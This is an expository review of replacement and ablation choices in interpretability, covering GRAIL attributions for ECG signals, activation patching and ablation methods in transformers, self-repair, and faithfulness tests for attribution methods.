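Single readings are an awkward unit for a signal such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity hundreds of times a second. Cardiologists read a heartbeat as a sequence of named waves: a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a T wave as the heart recovers. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, score these regions instead, and they replace a missing region with a newly generated one:

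1. Divide the signal into regions, using a cardiologist's annotations or an automatic method.
2. Describe each region by a few features, such as its average level, slope, variability and peak height.
3. To hide a feature, draw another value for it from a set of reference recordings.
4. Generate a new stretch of signal that has the resulting features and joins up with the signal on either side.
5. Run the model on the new signal, and average its output over several draws.

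The generator is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces random curves of a chosen smoothness. By default, the reference recordings come from the normal class, so a region's score measures how much its departure from normal contributed to the prediction. A few features cannot capture every detail of a wave, so GRAIL treats the leftover detail in each region as one more feature.

GRAIL scores features with Owen values, a version of Shapley values for features that belong to groups. Owen values use only the orders in which features of the same region are added one after another, whereas Shapley values use every order. For example, QRS height, QRS width and T-wave height can be added in six orders, and Owen values leave out the two in which T-wave height comes between the QRS features. A region's score is the sum of its features' scores, and the region scores add up to the difference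 between the model's actual output and its average output when every region is regenerated.

GRAIL scored the QRS complex highest in 31 of 40 abnormal heartbeats of a kind that cardiologists recognize from that region. It can also score facts about the patient on the same scale as parts of the signal. In a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a larger average effect (1.66) than any part of the signal, including the QRS complex (1.43), while sex had little effect (0.24). When Menadjiev and colleagues changed only the patient's age to a typical value, the output moved by a similar amount. This is evidence that the model relies on age, which a method that scores only the signal would miss.

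### One explanation, two removal rules

Menadjiev and colleagues tested every explanation with two rules for removing a region. The "realistic" rule regenerates the region with GRAIL's generator, and the "neutral" rule splices in a filler that need not look realistic. Under each rule, they removed each region in turn, recorded how much the model's output changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the explanation's scores. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table compares GRAIL, using the regions it was given, with the best of 12 competing methods in each column.

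| Dataset | Recordings | GRAIL, realistic | Best rival, realistic | GRAIL, neutral | Best rival, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 30 | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic signals with patient-style data | 30 | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG, single heartbeats | 100 | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG, heart thickening | 20 | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
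| Engine sensor | 24 | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 24 | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats every rival on all six datasets under the realistic rule, but at least one rival beats it on all six under the neutral rule. On the first synthetic dataset, all 12 rivals have negative scores under the realistic rule and positive scores under the neutral one. Menadjiev and colleagues, who report scores under both rules, present this as a warning against testing explanations with only one.

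The paper's claim that GRAIL still scores highest on real data under the neutral rule is wrong. On single heartbeats, eight of the 12 rival methods scored higher than GRAIL's 0.374. GRAIL does perform more consistently on this data than on synthetic signals, since its score is clearly positive under both rules.

The realistic rule is not an independent test, because it removes regions using the same generator that GRAIL used to compute its scores. An explanation based on a generator should predict that generator's effects well. Input marginalization had the same advantage when the deletion test used BERT's words.

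The "realistic" rule is also not very realistic on the first synthetic dataset, which consists of random noise with patterns inserted into it. The generator produces smooth curves, which are a poor model of noise, and Menadjiev and colleagues found that it fits these signals worse than it fits heartbeats. When it replaces a noisy stretch with a smooth one, the classifier may respond to the smoothness. GRAIL's largest lead over the other methods, 0.872 against −0.114, therefore comes from a dataset where its replacements are least realistic.

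In a smaller comparison on the same kind of data, the Gaussian process scored 0.66 under the realistic rule and −0.09 under the neutral rule, while a neural generator scored 0.61 and 0.34. The negative score under the neutral rule therefore seems to come from the Gaussian process rather than from regenerating regions in general.

Menadjiev and colleagues checked the generator directly and found that its uncertainty is miscalibrated. If it were calibrated, its predicted 90% range, for example, would contain the real region 90% of the time. The largest gap between the predicted and actual shares ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. GRAIL averages the model's output over the generator's draws, so a spread that is too wide or too narrow can distort the scores. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of a good generator.

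The samples are small, and the results vary between runs. GRAIL's lead under the realistic rule is too large to be due to chance, but its exact scores are less certain. In a separate experiment on the first synthetic dataset, it scored between 0.62 and 0.64 instead of 0.872. On single heartbeats, it scored between 0.67 and 0.70 instead of 0.828.

That experiment compared drawing values for the hidden features from all recordings, the normal class, the predicted class, a foil class, and a distribution conditioned on the remaining features. The scores differed by less than 0.03 on each of three datasets when GRAIL received the correct regions. Menadjiev and colleagues infer that the choice of reference changes what an explanation means but not how faithful it is. Alternatively, the test may be too coarse to detect a difference, because changes in the regions' scores affect the result only if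 they change the regions' order.

Comparing the scores with cardiologists' annotations requires no removal rule. On single heartbeats, GRAIL had an AUPRC of 0.587, while the best competing method had 0.607. This is mainly evidence of plausibility, but GRAIL's large lead under its own removal rule does not appear in this comparison.

GRAIL also depends on good regions. When it found them itself, its score on single heartbeats under the realistic rule fell from 0.828 to 0.496. Explaining one heartbeat takes GRAIL more than ten seconds, but a network trained to imitate it takes a fraction of a second and is somewhat less accurate.

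### Why conditional and marginal scores were identical

Two of the five references, marginal and conditional, gave exactly the same region scores. The scores were identical even for real heartbeats, whose features were about three times as strongly correlated as those of the synthetic signals. This counts against Menadjiev and colleagues' initial explanation, that the features were nearly independent and so the two rules drew almost the same values.

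The reason is in the arithmetic of Owen values. Let h and w be the height and width of the QRS complex, arriving in that order. Their contributions add up to

[v(h) − v(∅)] + [v(h, w) − v(h)] = v(h, w) − v(∅)

where ∅ means that both are missing. The conditional rule changes v(h), because it draws a width that suits the known height. But v(h) cancels out, so the rule moves credit between height and width without changing the total for the QRS complex. The same holds when other regions are already present. What remains depends only on signals in which each region is either complete or missing altogether.

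GRAIL's conditional rule draws a feature using only the other features of the same region. When a whole region is missing, no features remain to condition on, so GRAIL uses marginal replacement instead, and the conditional and marginal rules give the same region scores.

Menadjiev and colleagues' conclusion that a conditional reference can never change which regions matter holds for their version of conditional replacement, but not in general. A rule that sampled the missing QRS complex conditional on the patient's T wave would change v whenever the two waves are related. Marginal and conditional replacement gave different Shapley values in the two-word model, where each word can count as a region. GRAIL's scores are identical under both because it ignores relationships between regions, so they are not evidence that the choice is unimportant for time series.

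## Replacing internal activations in transformers

Researchers face the same choice when they remove part of a network instead of part of its input. To find out which components produce a behaviour, they overwrite one component's output during a run and measure how the prediction changes. In a transformer, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Each component outputs a list of numbers, called an activation. The network adds these outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

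Ablation means overwriting an activation to remove its contribution. Leaving out an attention head amounts to adding zeros, but later layers learned to work with the head's usual output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The main alternatives to zero correspond closely to the replacement rules for inputs.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Similar rule for inputs |
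|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero embedding |
| Mean | Its average over many prompts | Average example as baseline |
| Resample | Its value on a random prompt | Marginal replacement |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that differs in one fact | Chosen foil |
| Counterfactual mean | Its average over many matched prompts | Average of many foils |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | Learned replacement value |

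Zero and mean ablation can give almost the same results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate units that matter for grammar and compared the drops in performance. The drops correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Much of the research on ablation uses GPT-2, so its findings about zero ablation may not carry over to newer models.

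### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

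If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the third run, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Researchers then repeat the third run for other components, layers and positions.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

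Here are some invented logits for one attention head.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Patched | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The effect is 4.5 / 9 = 0.5, so this head alone restores half the difference. Because "Rome" is the foil in the output, a head that raised the logits of all cities equally would score zero. Such a head's effect would not cancel out if the metric were the probability of "Paris". Using probability can also miss components that hurt performance. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their test missed one such head when it used probability but found it when it used the logit difference.

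Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call copying clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising" and copying corrupted activations into a clean run "noising". Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for a prediction, and noising tests whether it is necessary. For example, if a prediction requires both head A and head B, denoising either head alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the prediction. If one of the heads is enough, denoising either one restores the prediction, but noising only one does nothing.

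### Noise or a matching token

Patching requires a corrupted prompt, and in 2023 researchers commonly made one in two ways. Meng and colleagues had used a form of occlusion, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The alternative, a token swap, replaces the key tokens with similar ones of the same length, as in the landmark example. Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison of the two methods, using denoising and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

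A factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence that facts are processed there. With token swaps, the peak almost disappeared. When the number of layers restored together was varied, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper result.

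Their other main task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a model should predict "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit, a set of attention heads that work together. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and patched each head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results for the probability of the correct name.

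| Heads in the circuit | Role | Found with noise | Found with token swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy a name to the output | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a name appears twice | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | Make the correct name less likely | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
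| Induction heads | Help to detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each kind of corruption identified six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. Both sets omitted most of the name movers, which are central to the task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every version of the method found all three name movers. The choice of token therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between noise and a swap.

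Noise may also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the missing name, much as unfamiliar fillers can in the input. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. A swap kept this pattern but exchanged the names, while noise left 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one head that detects repeated names look harmful, although that head normally helps.

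Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results based on noise are illusory. They recommend swapping tokens and measuring the effect by logit difference, with noise as a fallback when no matching token exists.

### What later work kept and revised

Heimersheim and Nanda repeated the advice against noise a year later and wrote that few researchers still used noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it, at Meng and colleagues' level, to locate facts in four models, although it also checks the locations with gradients and by disabling MLPs.

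A more recent test supports the concern about noise but suggests the harm is limited. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with noise or replaced its tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in six of ten cases.

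The two kinds of corruption nevertheless gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31. They disagreed at layer 3, where restoring the activation at the last position recovered 1% of the switch to French after corruption with noise and 47% after corruption with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise damaged the phrase so badly that later heads could not combine its parts. They also write that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but their figures show lower recovery with noise. Noise seems to have hidden most of what the model had computed by layer 3.

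The advice to use closely matched tokens needs more revision. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared noising with denoising for every attention head. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted run, clean head) − Y(clean run, corrupted head) + Y(corrupted)

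where Y is the logit difference. They proved that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond to changes in a nearly linear way. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads similarly after a name swap, with a rank correlation of 0.919. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol", the correlation fell to 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

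Close prompts give consistent rankings, but they can do so by hiding part of the circuit. Noising ranked one induction head second of all 144 heads with three unrelated names, but with swapped names it ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit. This is probably because a swap still leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect repetition behave much as before, whereas three unrelated names remove the repetition.

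### What a matched prompt hides

Patching never removes information that the two prompts share. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognize a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country. Those components have nearly the same activations in both runs, so copying their activations from one run to the other changes almost nothing, and they can score zero even if the model needs them.

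The choice of matched prompt therefore decides which question the experiment answers. Heimersheim and Nanda list several partners for "The Colosseum is in":

| Matched prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where the model represents the language of the prompt |
| "The Louvre is in" | Where it represents the landmark and recalls the fact |
| The same landmark, with "in the city of" changed to "in the country of" | Where it determines which fact to recall |

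They recommend small changes when searching for components, because these help show what each component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

Averaging over similar prompts has the same limitation. If every prompt in the sample ends where a name belongs, a component that signals "a name comes next" has about the same activation each time, so replacing its activation with the average preserves the signal. Zero ablation would remove the signal but could also damage the network in other ways.

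### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the percentage of the model's logit difference that remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit when they replaced the ablated activations with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names.

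Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Faithfulness scores were lower when they replaced the heads outside the circuit with values from a single corrupted prompt rather than with averages. Scores were much higher when they ablated individual connections between heads rather than whole heads. Wang and colleagues had specified the token positions at which each head matters, and ignoring those positions lowered the scores.

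Some versions of the test scored the circuit above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the remaining circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

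The ablation value can change which circuit is correct. One example is a small transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each character's position. Resampling does no damage because an activation from another input contains the same positions. The connection therefore appears unnecessary under resampling, but it appears essential under zero ablation, which erases the positions.

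Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three automatic search methods that used resampling, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also defined the correct circuit by resampling, and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to a set of prompts and a way of ablating the rest of the network. They suggest using zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the answer a name, and mean ablation to find the mechanism that determines which name. This is sensible, but a large effect under zero ablation is weak evidence on its own, because setting activations to zero may have disrupted something unrelated.

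### Optimizing the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. They want a component's importance to reflect only deletion.

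Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( f with the component set to a, f ) ]

where L measures the difference between two predictions, and E averages over the prompts for the task. They start from the component's average activation and improve the constant by gradient descent. A replacement that ignores the input cannot do less damage than a*, even if it is random. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from many constants, and none of those does better than a*.

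Li and Janson applied all six kinds of ablation in the first table to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They measured the damage from ablating each head and MLP.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
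| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation for the median component, and Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. The low damage from optimal ablation follows from its definition, so it is not evidence that the importance scores are better. The high correlation with counterfactual ablation is better evidence because the definition doesn't guarantee it, but only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard.

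*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared counterfactual ablation with mean and zero ablation on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most. The paper attributes this to the inserted activations pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Li and Janson probably found a milder effect because their matched prompts used random names, so the new activations did not favour the wrong name in the original sentence.

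Optimal ablation also made small circuits match the full model much more closely. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best IOI circuits differed from the full model by 32% less than under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Some of this gain may come from the constants that replace the ablated components rather than from the circuit. The optimizer fits these constants to reproduce the model's output, so they can supply whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. Like matched prompts, optimal ablation can therefore miss the components that normally provide this shared information.

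Li and Janson also repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with an optimized constant in place of noise on the subject's tokens. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. They had trained the constant to maximize recovery, which may partly explain the higher peak but cannot explain the lower recovery in the middle layers. The middle-layer results are therefore stronger evidence that the constant locates components more precisely.

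### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that patching and ablation can disagree about a component even in a very simple model. The model adds up contributions from its components and makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of the total:

s(x) = b + Σ βᵢ αᵢ(x)

αᵢ(x) is the activation of component i, βᵢ is its fixed weight in the decision, and b collects everything else. Take an input B that the model answers "no", and a matched input A that it answers "yes". On input B,

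patching component i from A changes s by βᵢ [ αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B) ]

ablating component i changes s by −βᵢ αᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much a component's value differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how far its value on one input is from zero. Without further assumptions, knowing one doesn't limit what the other can be.

Khemais's example has any number of identical components. With two, both weights are 1 and b is 0.

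| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Input B, component 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Input B, component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The components are identical, so the results are the same for component 2. Patching any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each component is decisive, while one who only ablated would conclude that each is dispensable. Both measurements are accurate, although Khemais describes patching as overstating importance and ablation as understating it. The patch adds strong evidence for "yes", whereas the ablation only removes some of the evidence for "no".

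The formulas also show why patching between matched prompts misses components that have the same value on both. If a component's value is 5 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it changes the total by 5.

The disagreement is another case of different replacement values giving different scores, as with "superb" in the movie review. In a real transformer, components also interact, which the simple model ignores. Khemais tested small transformers with 39 ablations and found that the simple model's predictions were less accurate when these interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83).

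### Apparent self-repair

Ablation can also underrate a component because later parts of the network make up for its loss, an effect called self-repair. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers that had little effect until they ablated the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup components by removing the main circuit and looking for components that become important only then.

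*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already counteracting it in the intact network, and that ablation only reveals this. If so, the term "self-repair" is misleading, because it suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it.

They place every ablation on a single scale. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on two matched prompts, and let Δ be its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the original. Setting the neuron to the value v is then a dose of

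λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, so m = 2 and Δ = −2.

| Value given to the neuron on the true statement | Dose |
|---|---|
| 3, its own value | +1 |
| 2, the midpoint | 0 |
| 1, its value on the false statement | −1 |
| 0, zero ablation | −2 |

Zero ablation here pushes the model further towards "false" than a real false statement would. In Khemais's example, however, zero ablation is a dose of only +0.33, while patching is −1. The dose from mean ablation is close to 0 on average, but it can be large for pairs with very similar activations, because the formula divides by Δ. The strength of each ablation thus depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

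Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gave these core neurons different doses and measured the contribution of later neurons and other small units:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core neurons. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the verdict grew as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 over the range of doses.

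If a backup switched on only after damage, the graph should bend rather than form a straight line. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This supports a steady response over a switch, though so few doses cannot rule out other smooth curves. Seven of the ten testable IOI heads followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

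The evidence covers one main task and only units whose weights are associated with words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The response also levels off beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation can exceed that dose. Even if nothing in the network reacts to damage, a single ablation still underrates the core neurons, because the counterweights offset part of the loss. Measuring the response at several doses would show how much they offset.

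Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that not every "backup" head compensates when the name movers are ablated. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the ablation, while another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Wang and colleagues had replaced activations with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual corrupted prompts, so whether a head looks like a backup may depend on the ablation method.

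The rest of the network can even make the damage from ablation worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

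## Testing which explanation is more faithful

Tests that remove parts of an input need a rule for what to put in their place, and explanations built with the same rule score better on them. For example, input marginalization and GRAIL each did best when the test used their own kind of replacement, but not when it used another kind.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that leave-one-out always gets the top score on some of these tests. One test removes each word separately and calculates the rank correlation between the changes in output and the explanation's scores. Leave-one-out scores are those changes, so the correlation is exactly 1 whenever the test and the explanation use the same rule for removing a word. On movie reviews, LIME's correlation was 0.527 and a random ranking's was 0.004. Leave-one-out's perfect score doesn't measure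 its faithfulness, because it would score 1 even with a filler that badly distorted the model's output.

Zhou and Shah argue that if a test measures the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. Their method builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It beat LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out on the measures it optimized, and it needed fewer deletions than any of them to flip a prediction. They found little sign that the search exploits quirks of the model. But both the search and the tests deleted words, so the results cannot show whether the rankings would hold under another replacement rule.

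### How the rule enters comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For a text x with L words, Zhou and Shah define the two most common measures as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(only the top l words of x) ]

where both sums run from l = 0 to L. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The replacement rule determines the second term in each bracket, because the missing words need a substitute or have to be deleted.

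The two-word model from earlier shows how much this matters. It reads only word 1, and the two words match in 90% of inputs. For the input (A, A), a correct explanation ranks word 1 above word 2.

| Rule used by the test | Comprehensiveness, correct | Comprehensiveness, wrong | Sufficiency, correct | Sufficiency, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Conditional | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
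| Mask that the model treats as A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct explanation does clearly better than the other under marginal replacement but only slightly better under conditional replacement, because conditioning on word 2 usually brings back the original word 1. If the model treats the mask as A, the test does not distinguish the two explanations.

For longer texts, about half the terms in each sum come from inputs with more than half the words missing, and Hase and colleagues found large differences between the rules on such inputs. Both sums also include the output for a text with every word removed. This term is the same for all explanations of an input, so it doesn't affect how they rank, but it makes scores from different models or rules hard to compare.

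A random ranking is a useful check on any such measure. Zhou and Shah also tried adding words back from least to most important and measuring how steadily the output rises. The random ranking scored 0.599, higher than every real method, so they concluded that the measure is flawed. This probably happened because a good ranking adds the unimportant words first, and a rank correlation gives their small, erratic effects as much weight as the large effects that follow.

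### Asking an editor to flip the prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the important words with realistic ones instead of blanks. Their test uses a second language model, the editor:

1. Find the 10% of tokens that the explanation scored highest and replace them with a mask symbol.
2. Give the masked text to the editor, together with the foil label, the one that the explained model considers second most likely.
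3. Have the editor fill the gaps, and run the explained model on the finished text.
4. If the prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the editors by masking 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and fine-tuning three language models to restore the originals, given the correct label. The explained model sees only the editor's text, with no masks. A better explanation should require masking fewer tokens.

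Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explained predictions from two kinds of Gemma-2b model, one fine-tuned for each task and the other tuned only to follow instructions. They measured how unfamiliar the altered texts were by calculating the probability that the explained model assigned to each one. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. The table shows the range over six attribution methods on SST-2, the movie-review dataset.

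| Replacement | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.7% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Editor, Pythia-2.8B | 0.8–2.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Editor, GPT-J-6B | 5.2–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Attention masking | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown token | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every text with mask or unknown tokens was out of distribution, while the editors' texts rarely were. This is strong evidence against using these tokens to test explanations of such a model.

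The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. About 1% of the original reviews exceed the threshold by definition, so the test flagged masked reviews less often than real ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning erases the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize odd text. If so, the figures are low because the detector stopped working, and they aren't evidence that the classifier treats a mask as missing information. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, deletion reached 8.8% for the fine-tuned model.

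Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then checked whether different replacement rules rank the attribution methods in the same order. For each text, they ranked the methods by how much masking each needed, then correlated the rankings from three editors and four kinds of occlusion. All seven rules agreed closely for the fine-tuned model, but only the editors agreed with each other for the instruction-tuned model, where correlations involving occlusion were low. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which fits the percentages above. But the editors' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three learned the same task from the same kind of examples and would share any resulting bias.

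The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked across the three editors. Lower is better. A text whose prediction never changed counts as 50%.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
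| Erasure (zero embedding) | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Erasure, a form of occlusion that replaces one token's embedding at a time with zeros, clearly beat the random ranking on two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, for the fine-tuned model, and by less for the instruction-tuned one. Because the test doesn't replace embeddings with zeros, this is better evidence for occlusion than a win in a deletion test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test any attribution method that uses realistic replacements, so their results do not show whether one would have done better.

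On AG-News, no method consistently beat the random ranking for the instruction-tuned model. With both Pythia editors, the random ranking did better than all six methods. But at most 21.5% of the predictions changed with any method, so most texts counted as 50%. Perhaps the explanations were poor, or the editors could not turn a sports story into a business story by rewriting half of it.

The test's main weakness is that the editor is given the foil label. If it receives "The ___ is dull but the acting is superb" with the label "negative", it can flip the prediction by filling the gap with "ending is a disaster and the plot", even though the classifier may never have relied on the missing word. The test then measures where a decisive phrase can go rather than which words produced the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model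 being explained.

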